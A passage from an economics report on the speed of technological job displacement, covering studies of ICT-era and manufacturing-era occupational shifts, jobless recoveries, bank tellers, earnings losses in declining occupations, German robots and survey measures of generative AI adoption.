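An effect of 0.099 means employment ended up about 10 percent higher, and 0.190 means about 21 percent higher. The paper's text gives these effects as 0.1 and 0.2 percent, which is about a hundred times too small. In the manufacturing episode, four fifths of the 40-year effect occurred within 20 years. In the ICT episode, only two fifths did, and that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Employment in ICT-intensive occupations did not clearly outpace employment in other occupations until after 2000.

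Wages in those occupations moved much sooner, rising faster than other wages between 1980 and 1990, though the advantage faded after 2000. The census did not collect wage data before 1940, so Adão and colleagues could not run the same test on the earlier period. But in a national wage series, manufacturing pay relative to other nonfarm pay was about the same in the mid-1920s as in 1900.

The early rise in wages is evidence against the idea that employment grew slowly because computers spread slowly. If employers' demand for these workers had built up slowly, wages and employment should have risen gradually together. Wages rise quickly without a rise in employment when demand jumps and few people can take the jobs.

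A simplified version of the paper's model makes the point with numbers. Let *D* be the percentage by which employment in the favoured occupations would grow if their relative wage stayed the same. Let *θ* be the percentage by which employers cut back for each 1 percent rise in that wage, and let *η* be the percentage by which existing workers move in. Then, to begin with,

rise in relative wage = *D* / (*η* + *θ*)

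rise in relative employment = *η* × *D* / (*η* + *θ*)

Suppose *D* is 30 percent and *θ* is 3. If existing workers can't move, *η* is 0, so the wage rises by 10 percent and employment doesn't change. If *η* is 3, the wage rises by 5 percent and employment rises by 15 percent. Adão and colleagues could reproduce the ICT episode with *η* at zero and the manufacturing episode with a higher *η*, without changing anything else about how the economy works.

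In the model, employment in the ICT case grows because the higher wage attracts young people who are still choosing what to learn. They replace older workers who retire, and the wage advantage shrinks as more young people enter. The pace of change therefore depends on how fast one generation replaces another, even if employers are ready for the technology much earlier.

This reading assumes that nothing else raised wages in these occupations or reduced the supply of workers to them in the 1980s. The ICT score is also rough. It counts an industry's spending on everything from software to telecommunications and films, then sorts industries into just four levels. As a result, its top ten occupations include clergy, hairdressers and four kinds of teacher. The number of teachers depends heavily on pupil numbers and public budgets, so some of the slow growth may have little to do with computers.

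Adão and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score for how much cognitive work an occupation involves, which ranks chemical engineers highest. The employment effects were similar, at 0.041 after 20 years and 0.141 after 40. The wage effect was larger, at 0.076 after 20 years, and grew to 0.136 after 40. The early rise in wages therefore appears with either score, but the later fading appears only with the original one.

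### Task distance and the young

In the ICT episode, the effect on young men's employment was 124 percent larger than the effect on older men's. In the manufacturing episode it was only 21 percent larger, a difference that could be due to chance. Adão and colleagues conclude that young entrants drove all of the growth in ICT-intensive occupations. That is slightly too strong, since the estimate for older men is above zero, though it is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

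The 40-year figures also don't measure what happened to the men who were already working in 1980. The oldest men in the older group were 64 in 2019, so everyone in it was 25 or younger, or not yet born, in 1980. The 20-year figures are a better measure of the effect on men already at work, although they include some later entrants. For men aged 30 to 64, the effect after 20 years was 0.121 in the manufacturing episode and 0.015 in the ICT episode. The researchers also tracked each birth cohort from one census to the next. After 1900 nearly all cohorts moved towards the favoured occupations together, while after 1980 the growth came from differences between cohorts.

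Their explanation is skill specificity, the degree to which the skills that a new technology calls for differ from those that other workers already have. To measure it they calculated the task distance between occupations. They described each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks, and compared two occupations *A* and *B* by adding up, over the three kinds of task,

(share in *A*) × log(share in *A* / share in *B*)

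The sum is zero if the two mixes are identical. Suppose a job is 60 percent cognitive, 20 percent routine and 20 percent manual. Its distance from a job with a 50-30-20 mix is about 0.03, and its distance from a job with a 20-60-20 mix is about 0.44. Other research has found that workers move more often between occupations with similar tasks.

The most ICT-intensive occupations in 1980 were less like other occupations than the most manufacturing-intensive ones had been in 1900. A farm labourer who took a factory job in 1910 exchanged one kind of manual work for another, even if he had to move to a city. A machine operator in 1985 would have found it harder to become a systems analyst.

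Distance between occupations also mattered within the ICT episode. The 40-year employment effect was 0.119 for an ICT-intensive occupation at an average distance from others, and 0.045 for one that was one standard deviation more distant. The wage effect was larger for the more distant occupation. Employers seem to have raised pay most where the fewest workers from other occupations could do the work.

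The weakest part of this evidence is the description of work in 1900. No comprehensive record of tasks exists for that period, so Adão and colleagues used descriptions published in 1977 and assumed that occupations ranked in roughly the same order at both dates. Describing a job by only three kinds of task is also coarse. Nearly 40 percent of the men in the 1900 sample were farmers or farm labourers, so the result depends a good deal on how similar farm and factory work were.

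Evidence from other countries fits the account of the later period. In all 17 developed countries with suitable data, employment in ICT-intensive occupations grew faster among younger workers. In Germany, where many young people enter a trade through formal training, the number of trainees grew most in the occupations that used the most ICT.

The study measures movement into occupations that technology helped, so it can't show how quickly people lost work in occupations that technology replaced. It also leaves out women, who did much of the typing and filing that computers took over. But it is relevant to what happens after a job loss. If the growing occupations need skills that existing workers lack, a displaced worker may not find a good job, even when jobs are plentiful overall.

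### Routine jobs and recessions

Research on the timing of routine job losses suggests that they were much less gradual. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu (2020) found that essentially all of the job losses in middle-skill routine occupations in the United States over about 35 years occurred in economic downturns.

American employment used to recover along with output after a recession, but since the early 1990s it has recovered slowly, a pattern known as a jobless recovery. Before 1990, employment grew by a little over 5 percent in the two years after a recession ended, compared with just under 1 percent after the recessions since then. Jaimovich and Siu find that routine occupations can account for the difference, because routine jobs did not come back.

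A smooth long-run trend is compatible with losses like these. An occupation that shrinks by 20 percent over ten years loses 2.2 percent of its jobs a year if the decline is steady, as in the first section's gradual example. If the whole loss falls in a two-year recession and employment is stable in the other eight years, the occupation loses about 10.6 percent in each recession year.

At the cautious attrition rate of 4 percent a year used in the first section, even a complete hiring freeze would achieve well under half of that reduction, and employers would have to lay off about 12,400 people. Layoffs would probably be higher still, because workers quit less often in recessions. Yet censuses at the beginning and end of the decade would record the same 20 percent fall in both cases.

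Employers lay off routine workers when sales fall, as they always have. Technology matters most in the recovery, when employers find they can manage without rehiring. Workers who lose their jobs this way may reasonably blame the recession, and may wait for jobs that won't return.

Jaimovich and Siu's accounting of jobless recoveries shows which jobs were missing, but it can't prove that computers were the reason. Heavy losses in recessions are also not specific to the computer era, since industries with a lot of routine work already cut hours more than others in recessions before 1986 across developed countries. The change that needs explaining is that the jobs stopped returning after recessions.

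### Other countries

If computers prevented routine jobs from returning after recessions in the United States, they should have done the same in other rich countries, which used similar technology and also lost middle-skill jobs. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this with 71 recessions in 17 countries, including the United States, between 1970 and 2011. They divided each economy into 28 industries and scored each by how routine its work was. Finance, retail and several kinds of manufacturing scored highest, and farming, transport and education lowest.

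They compared the growth of hours worked before and after 1985. For an industry whose work was one standard deviation more routine than average, the table shows how much faster or slower hours grew than in that industry's ordinary years. The figures are roughly percentage points of growth per year, and those for the later period combine two of the paper's estimates.

| Phase | 17 countries, to 1985 | 17 countries, from 1986 | US, to 1985 | US, from 1986 |
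|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession year | −0.72 | −0.52 | −0.50 | −1.43 |
| First year of recovery | −0.57 | −0.84 | +0.66 | −1.35 |
| Second year of recovery | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.47 | −0.19 |

Across the 17 countries, routine-intensive industries recovered about as well after 1985 as before. In the United States, they recovered slightly faster than other industries before 1985 and more slowly afterward. Only the American change in the first year of recovery is clearly larger than chance would produce. The American industry data begin in 1977, so the "before" column for the United States covers only the downturns of the early 1980s.

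Recoveries in general also did not become noticeably more jobless across the 17 countries. Output grew about 1.1 percentage points less in the first year of recovery after 1985 than it had before. Growth in hours slowed by about 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Measuring technology by industries' exposure to industrial robots did not change the conclusion. Measuring it by ICT's share of capital gave some sign of weaker job growth in the first year of recovery, but not in the second.

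This is good evidence that modern technology doesn't produce jobless recoveries wherever employers adopt it, but weaker evidence against Jaimovich and Siu's finding about when routine jobs disappear. Jaimovich and Siu studied occupations, whereas Graetz and Michaels studied industries, and a bank can replace clerks with loan officers without changing the total hours its staff work.

Graetz and Michaels split hours worked by education and found suggestive evidence that recessions became harder on middle-skill workers after 1985, which fits Jaimovich and Siu's account. They found no sign that recoveries became harder on these workers. Even in the United States, middle-skill workers in routine-intensive industries did not fare especially badly in recent recessions, which counts somewhat against the view that computers were replacing them in particular.

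Conditions particular to the United States may have turned a slow technological change into a sudden one. Graetz and Michaels mention differences in how American firms adopt technology, extensions of unemployment benefits and the decline of unions, which may have made it easier for firms to replace workers in a slump. They don't test these explanations against each other. If institutions explain the difference, the same technology can displace workers gradually in one country and abruptly in another.

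### What employers asked for after the Great Recession

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used job advertisements to compare American metropolitan areas hit hard by the 2007 to 2009 recession with areas hit less hard. Employers raised their skill requirements more in the hard-hit areas.

Employers' higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015. If employers had become choosier only because so many people were looking for work, they should have relaxed these requirements as the labour market recovered. Requirements also rose more in the metropolitan areas and firms where capital investment rose more. The effect was strongest in routine office-type occupations, where relative wages also rose, which is hard to explain by a surplus of applicants alone.

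Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession accelerated a shift towards technology that saves routine labour and towards the more skilled workers who use it. In their 2016 working paper, they report that the change came partly from existing firms raising their requirements and partly from newer firms replacing older ones. The job advertisements reflected a real change in whom employers hired.

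The study covers only one, unusually deep recession. It also measures the skills employers wanted, so it can't show how many routine workers lost their jobs to software. Still, it supplies a mechanism that Jaimovich and Siu's timing evidence lacks. It also compares places within one country, so differences between national institutions can't explain the result.

Timing matters for workers because it affects how much competition they face. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn's warning that when changes come in recessions, many workers see their skills lose value at once. If the same changes came gradually, these workers would still need retraining, but far fewer would need it at the same time. Levy Yeyati's model of a retraining queue, described in the first section, produces lasting losses because many workers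 need retraining at the same time. Adão and colleagues' results suggest a further difficulty, since older workers were slow to enter the occupations that computers helped, even when those occupations paid well.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

People who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite bank tellers. American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and many more from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of the teller's most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. Yet the number of tellers did not fall as the machines spread, and it grew between 2002 and 2007.

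Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, traces the survival of teller jobs to changes in bank branches. The number of tellers is

tellers = branches × tellers per branch

Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, increasing the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them other services.

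Bessen's figures show that new branches made up for most of the loss. Multiplying 13/20 by 1.43 gives 0.93, so on these averages the number of urban tellers would have fallen by about 7 percent. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 percent to keep teller numbers level. Congress also removed most restrictions on interstate branching in 1994, which gave banks a reason to expand besides cheaper branches. Cash machines clearly didn't eliminate tellers, but they may not have contributed much to the growth in teller numbers.

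That growth ended soon after the last year in Bessen's branch figures. The table takes official counts from *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and its later editions for May 2007 and May 2011. The 2025 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and may differ slightly in coverage.

| Year | Tellers | Average change per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | – |
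| 2007 | 607,960 | +2.9% |
| 2011 | 544,150 | −2.7% |
| 2025 | 339,200 | −3.3% |

By 2025 the number of bank teller jobs had fallen 44 percent from its 2007 level. Vanguard's chief economist, writing in Fortune (2026), attributes much of this to mobile banking, which spread from about 2010. Cash machines did part of a teller's work, but customers still went to the bank to use them, whereas mobile banking let them skip the trip. The share of customers who called branches their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. In the equation above, cash machines had reduced tellers per branch while the number of branches rose, but mobile banking gave banks a reason to cut branches too.

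Mobile banking can't explain the whole decline, because almost a quarter of it had happened by May 2011, when mobile banking was new. The Great Recession and the banking crisis happened in the four years before that, and tellers do the kind of routine office work that Jaimovich and Siu found disappearing in downturns. The two official counts don't distinguish jobs lost to the crisis from those first lost to online banking. The Fortune article also says that technology was not the only cause.

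The case therefore supports different conclusions about the speed of displacement, depending on the end date. In 2007, more than thirty years after the first cash machines, it seemed to prove that automating a job's main tasks can leave employment intact. Despite that long period without losses, nearly half of the jobs had gone eighteen years later, largely because of a different technology that nobody had designed to replace tellers.

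Even so, the decline since 2007 averaged 3.2 percent a year, just under the 4 percent yardstick, so banks could in principle have managed most of it without layoffs. As noted in the first section, the Bureau projects a decline less than half as fast over the next decade. The change can still be abrupt for individual tellers, because when a bank closes a branch, every teller there needs a transfer or a new job on the same day.

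Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* estimates that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010, somewhat less than the official counts imply. Job postings fell by almost two thirds, so people who might have become tellers lost more opportunities than the job totals suggest.

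## The careers of workers in shrinking occupations

Banks could have cut most of the teller jobs lost since 2007 by leaving vacancies unfilled, but that doesn't show how the tellers fared. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people for decades, including those who leave the occupation. Economists have done this in Sweden, Norway and the United States using similar methods. They take everyone who worked in an occupation before it shrank and add up what each person earned afterwards.

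In all three countries these workers earned up to about 5 percent less than people who started in other occupations. Workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs lose far more, but part of the difference comes from how researchers measure the losses.

### Three studies of occupational decline

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed about 877,000 Swedes who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985. They added up each person's earnings from 1986 to 2013. They counted an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States fell by at least 25 percent between 1984 and 2016. They used American data because it distinguishes small occupations that later Swedish records merge, such as typists and secretaries, and employment in Sweden fell in much the same occupations. About 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in an occupation that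 went on to decline.

A fall of 25 percent over 32 years averages only 0.9 percent a year. Some of the occupations shrank much faster, but the threshold also includes many whose decline could easily have happened through retirements and quits alone.

The difference in earnings between the two groups combines three things:

measured gap = effect on workers in declining occupations − effect on workers in other occupations + difference that would have existed anyway

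Suppose a new technology lowers typists' earnings by 4 percent and raises other people's by 1 percent. The measured gap is 5 percent, although the typists lost only 4 percent. Edin and colleagues therefore argue that their estimates are an upper limit. But the estimates could also be too low if people leaving declining occupations crowd into similar ones and hold down pay there. When the researchers left out groups of similar occupations in which only some were declining, the estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent.

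To remove differences that would have existed without the decline, they used regression to compare workers of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. Men in declining occupations had scored lower on Sweden's tests for military conscripts, but this difference almost disappeared after the adjustments.

The occupations might also have had different prospects from the start. If people in 1985 could see that an occupation would shrink, those with better options may have avoided it. Edin and colleagues therefore used forecasts from the 1986–87 *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted occupations into five groups, from "declining" to "increasing faster than average". Comparing occupations with the same forecast leaves mainly the declines that workers could not have expected.

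When the comparison adjusts only for personal characteristics, workers in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less than other workers over the 28 years and spent about six months less in work. When it also adjusts for the forecasts, earlier employment trends, industry and broad type of occupation, the losses were about 2 percent and two months. The second comparison is fairer, but it also involves milder declines. Employment in the declining occupations fell by 18 to 26 percent relative to others, compared with about 33 percent in the first. In both comparisons, workers lost roughly 1 percent of their earnings for each extra 10 percent that their occupation shrank.

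Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026) used the same 25 percent threshold in *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway*, but measured the decline in Norway itself, from 2007 to 2024. Their sample was 1.1 million employees aged 22 to 45. The declining occupations included secretaries, whose numbers fell by 3.5 percent a year, and library and mail clerks, whose numbers fell by 7.6 percent a year. They also included legislators, who have not been replaced by machines. Workers in declining occupations had 0.4 fewer years of employment, but nearly all of that gap disappeared after adjustments for personal characteristics. They still earned 4.7 percent less.

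Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026) linked the 2000 US census to earnings records up to 2020 for more than 2.4 million workers. In *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, they report that people who started in a declining occupation earned about 5 percent less in total, although they worked slightly more quarters. The growth or decline of a household head's occupation was much less closely related to the children's later occupations.

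The close agreement between the three results is partly a coincidence of how the losses were measured. The Norwegian figure of 4.7 percent is based on each person's total earnings relative to their pay in 2007. On that measure, the loss equals 1.2 years of starting pay over 18 years, or 6.7 percent of starting pay per year. Edin and colleagues made a similar calculation for Sweden and found a loss of 1.0 to 2.2 years of starting pay over 28 years, or 3.6 to 7.9 percent per year.

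The Norwegian estimate is also not statistically significant at the usual level. People who earned very little at first can strongly affect ratios to starting pay, and almost a tenth of the Norwegian sample were students. When Barth and colleagues measured the loss in kroner, they found a statistically firmer and apparently larger loss of about 1.0 million. Average pay in the slowest-growing quarter of occupations was about 377,000 kroner in 2007, at 2022 prices, so the loss equaled about 2.7 years of that pay.

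In Norway and the United States, the loss came from lower pay, as it had for many handloom weavers, rather than from less time in work. In Sweden, lost employment explains less than half of the 5 percent loss.

### Who lost most

Workers in the lowest-paid third of each declining occupation lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings. The average loss across all Swedish workers in these occupations was 2 to 5 percent, so the other two thirds must have lost between nothing and about 3 percent. The lowest-paid third also lost 1.2 to 1.4 years of employment, and extra unemployment and state retraining account for only about a fifth of that time.

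Lower-paid workers in declining occupations lost more than higher-paid ones, which suggests that they had more trouble finding new work. Edin and colleagues point out that if changing occupation were easy, the best typists should have lost most, because few of them would have been equally good at another job. People who stayed in declining occupations did not do significantly worse than those who left, although the two groups probably differed in other ways.

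The losses were larger during the Swedish recession of the early 1990s and again in the late 2000s, which fits the American evidence that routine jobs disappeared mainly in downturns. Workers who were 37 to 48 in 1985 had earnings losses similar to those of the younger group, and about half of their lost employment was due to earlier retirement.

### Mass layoffs and the China shock

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* provides the standard estimate of how much a sudden job loss reduces a worker's earnings. In that paper, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving American workers who left struggling firms earned about 25 percent less per year in the long run, and that their earnings had begun to fall before they left.

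Later estimates vary widely. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022) used the same method for seven European countries. They studied workers who had held their job for at least three years and left a workplace of 50 or more employees while it was cutting at least 30 percent of its staff. They matched each one with a similar worker who had not lost a job this way. Five years later, the job losers' earnings were about 10 percent lower in Denmark and Sweden and about 30 percent lower in Italy, Spain and Portugal. The losses were larger in southern Europe mostly because more of the job losers there were out of work.

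The table sets these estimates beside the studies of occupational decline.

| Event | Whose earnings count | Compared with | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining occupation, Sweden | Everyone in it in 1985 | Similar workers in other occupations | 2–5% over 28 years |
| Declining occupation, Norway | Everyone in it in 2007 | Similar workers in other occupations | 4.7% over 18 years |
| Declining occupation, US | Everyone in it in 2000 | Workers in other occupations | About 5% over 20 years |
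| Leaving a struggling firm, US | Long-serving workers who left | Workers who stayed with one employer | About 25% a year, long run |
| Mass layoff, Denmark and Sweden | Long-serving workers who lost their jobs | Similar workers who did not | About 10% in the fifth year |
| Mass layoff, Italy, Spain and Portugal | Long-serving workers who lost their jobs | Similar workers who did not | About 30% in the fifth year |

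Much of the gap may arise because the studies follow different people, as the second column shows. Layoff studies follow only people who lost a job, while the occupation studies average those people with everyone who stayed, retired or found a better job. If one in five workers in a shrinking occupation lost a job and then earned 25 percent less, while the rest lost no earnings, the average loss would be 5 percent. So an average this small doesn't show that sudden job losses were rare or harmless.

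The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at the same employer throughout, an unusually secure group. Bertheau and colleagues found that imposing this condition could double the estimated loss in their data. If it had the same effect in the American data, a comparison without it would have given a loss of 12 or 13 percent.

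The workers in layoff studies also had a lot to lose. People who have spent years at a large workplace often earn more than another employer would pay them for the same work. The share of the fall in wages that Bertheau and colleagues attribute to moves to lower-paying employers ranges from about 35 percent in Spain to nearly all of it in Portugal. This share may be smaller in the United States. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) estimate that such moves account for 17 percent of the earnings losses of workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession.

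These differences could account for most of the gap even if speed had no effect. There is some separate evidence that speed matters. When Edin and colleagues raised the threshold for decline above 25 percent, the estimated losses usually grew. They measured every decline over the same 32 years, so the occupations that shrank most also shrank fastest, and it is impossible to tell whether speed or size caused the larger losses. Either way, the average loss across these mostly slow declines is a poor guide to the losses from a fast one.

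Edin and colleagues think geographic spread may also have kept the losses down. A shrinking occupation usually has workers in many firms and places, and most of those firms stay in business. When a large plant closes, by contrast, hundreds of people look for work in the same town at once, and local shops lose customers.

The best-known case of a concentrated shock is the surge in Chinese exports to the United States in the 2000s, often called the China shock. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American areas whose factories competed with these imports still had lower employment and income per person in 2019, almost a decade after the surge levelled off. The people in those areas had not simply moved to growing regions or industries. But the China shock was both fast and concentrated, so economists can't tell from it whether its speed or its concentration did more to make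 the harm last. It also hit whole industries, so people in many occupations lost work together.

Slow decline and sudden job loss can also make each other worse. The economist Sarah Bana found that the difficulties of displaced American workers had more to do with falling demand for their occupation than with their former industry. When a plant closes, its workers can look for the same kind of job elsewhere, but they will have more trouble finding one if the whole occupation is shrinking.

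### German factories and industrial robots

German manufacturing provides more direct evidence of displacement through attrition. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. They had no count of the robots in each county, so they estimated it from the county's mix of industries and the number of robots each industry installed nationally. Carmakers, for example, added more than 100 robots per thousand workers.

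Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more service jobs. Neither estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, though other versions of the calculation support the same pattern.

The researchers then used social security records to find which workers accounted for the lost manufacturing jobs. In counties with more exposure to robots, people who already worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to be at their original plant in 2014 and less likely to have moved to another manufacturing plant. Most of the decline in manufacturing jobs came from fewer people entering the sector after 1994, especially young people who would otherwise have started their careers there. Many of them took service jobs instead, and in the more exposed areas more young people chose university over vocational training.

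The robots did not lead to mass layoffs. Factories moved many workers whose tasks had been automated to other tasks in the same plant, often in better-paid occupations. Dauth and colleagues suggest that employers did this because dismissing people was expensive and because automated plants had new work for them. AT&T had much less other work for the telephone operators it no longer needed after a cutover, which may be one reason its older operators fared so much worse.

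Average earnings hardly changed, but this average also combines gains and losses. Workers who stayed at their plant earned more as a result of automation, while those who had to leave earned significantly less and did not easily recover. Employers may have kept the people who would have done better anyway, so robots may not explain all of that difference. The finding on pay is less settled than the finding on job security. Dauth and colleagues had concluded in *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, that workers accepted lower wages in return for keeping their jobs.

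Labor institutions such as unions affected which workers lost jobs and pay. In Germany, the loss of manufacturing jobs was concentrated in areas where unions were weaker. In American data since 1980, Huetsch found that where more of the exposed workers belonged to unions, total employment in exposed work fell faster, and young workers lost more employment and pay relative to older ones. Huetsch argues that when layoffs are costly, firms cut hiring before they adopt a technology they expect to use, so protecting existing workers can make an occupation shrink sooner.

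### From one declining occupation to another

People who leave a shrinking occupation may move into another shrinking one. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) studied Americans who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024, focusing on occupations with high exposure to language models. They classified occupations as growing, stable or declining based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections, whereas the Scandinavian and American career studies used declines that had already happened.

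Song and colleagues report that people leaving a declining occupation were 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. That figure is a ratio of odds from a statistical model that adjusts for workers' characteristics and for the number of jobs in each occupation. The paper's shares of actual moves show a much weaker pattern:

| Occupation left | Entered a declining one | Entered a stable one | Entered a growing one |
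|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Stable | 23% | 47% | 29% |
| Growing | 18% | 33% | 50% |

Moves from one declining occupation to another were about 1.4 times as common as moves from a declining occupation to a growing one. People leaving declining occupations were much more likely than others to enter another declining one. About 10.1 percent of workers in declining occupations changed occupation each year, the same share as in stable ones.

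Song and colleagues counted a move between occupations as upward if typical earnings in the new occupation were at least 5 percent higher. For white workers aged 35 to 56 whose education ended with high school, they estimate that 43 percent of moves from a declining to a growing occupation were upward, compared with 30 percent of moves between declining occupations. Overall, people leaving declining occupations were more likely to move up than people leaving stable or growing ones, perhaps because many declining occupations paid less to begin with.

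This pattern existed before ChatGPT, so AI can't be its main cause. In *Trapped in Declining Occupations*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) found that between 2000 and 2020, American workers in declining occupations also often moved to other declining ones. Only 5 percent of all occupational changes in those years were from declining to growing occupations.

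## How fast generative AI has been adopted

Generative AI creates text, images, audio or video in response to a user's instructions. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) repeats the common claim that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer and the internet did. There is good evidence that it has spread faster than the computer, but whether it has outpaced the internet depends on the date from which adoption is counted. The surveys behind both comparisons count anyone who uses AI at all, so they are a poor measure of how much work it has taken over.

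### Two surveys

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the main American survey of AI use at work. Each quarter they survey about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 and ask those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the latest reading (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

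The early figures have since changed. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) gave 28.1 percent for August 2024, about five points below the current figure for that quarter. The revision affects the comparison with computers. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) concluded that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, but the version of their paper published in 2026 concludes that it spread faster.

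Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent by late 2025. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) dates the 10 percent figure to October 2025. It probably describes September, because a government shutdown stopped collection from 1 October to 13 November (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*).

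In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI use in any business function, and the share reporting it jumped to 17.3 percent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Bureau's results, puts the share at 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Consistent with this, the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a range of 17 to 20 percent for December to May.

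The Bureau changed the question again from 19 October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in response to an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two readings with the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

### Choosing year zero

The Census Bureau began asking workers about computers in 1984, and Bick and colleagues copied the wording of that question almost exactly to ask about generative AI. The shares of workers using each technology are therefore fairly comparable, but measuring how fast each one spread requires choosing a start date for it.

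Bick and colleagues measure adoption from the first mass-market product. For computers they use the IBM PC of 1981, the first to sell more than a million units, and for AI they use ChatGPT, released in November 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Esposito and Zhang instead measure from the first usable product, which they take to be those 1977 computers and GPT-2, a language model from February 2019. Both groups date the internet from 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic.

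| Technology | Share of workers using it | Years since first usable product | Years since first mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computers, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 1997 | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI, 2026 | 45% | 7 | 3.5 |

Generative AI has spread faster than computers did, whichever start dates one uses. Even counting AI from the release of GPT-2 in 2019 and computers from 1981, the dates least favourable to AI, AI reached 45 percent adoption in seven years, while computers took about twelve. AI has spread about as fast as the internet did if counted from GPT-2, and much faster if counted from ChatGPT.

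ChatGPT is a better starting point for that comparison than GPT-2, a research model that few people outside the field ever used. By contrast, anyone could buy an Apple II in 1977. Researchers had also used the internet for years before it opened commercially in 1995, so counting AI's research phase but not the internet's makes AI adoption look slower by comparison.

### Speed without a starting date

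Another way to compare the technologies is to measure how quickly each moved between two known levels, which makes year zero irrelevant. On the logistic curve from the first section, if use rises from a share *a*₁ to a share *a*₂ in *t* years and everyone eventually adopts, the diffusion rate is

*k* = [ln(*a*₂ / (1 − *a*₂)) − ln(*a*₁ / (1 − *a*₁))] / *t*

and the time from 10 to 90 percent is again 4.39/*k* years. For AI at work, the rise from 33.3 to 45.2 percent took one and three quarter years, which gives a *k* of about 0.29.

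| Technology | Measured rise | Points per year | Implied years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, workers | 25% to 46%, 1984–1993 | 2.3 | 42 |
| Internet, workers | 16% to 42%, 1997–2001 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Generative AI, workers | 33% to 45%, 2024–2026 | 6.8 | 15 |
| AI, businesses | 17% to 25%, 2025–2026 | 8.3 | 9 |

By this measure, AI is spreading among workers about three times as fast as computers did and about as fast as the internet did. Fifteen years is also close to the 16 years the mechanical cotton picker took to spread nationally, and less than half the roughly 37 years electric motors took to spread in factories.

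Under the old question, business adoption rose from 3.7 percent to just under 10 percent in two years, which also implies a spread of about nine years. The broader question produced a much higher level of adoption but hardly changed the estimated speed.

But the last column is a poor forecast. The same calculation, made in 1993, would have predicted that 71 percent of workers would use computers by 2003, but only 56 percent did. For the internet, it would have predicted 59 percent in 2003, but the actual figure was 42 percent. Adoption of both technologies slowed well before everyone used them, and adoption of AI could too. If only 60 percent of workers ever use AI, it has already reached three quarters of that share, and the implied time to go from 10 to 90 percent of it is about nine years.

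Short-term changes in AI use can also mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison found that by the following October about 41 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees were using AI, up from around 30 percent in February.

### Why "uses AI" is a weak measure

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Jeffrey Allen (2026), compares three surveys of American AI adoption at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of businesses used AI, while Bick and colleagues found that 41 percent of workers did. A survey of executives found that 78 percent of the labour force was employed at firms that used AI, whether or not those workers used it themselves.

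Jeffrey Allen thinks the gap exists mainly because the surveys count different things. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. Firms with 250 or more make up under 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI, so weighting firms by employment raises the estimated adoption rate.

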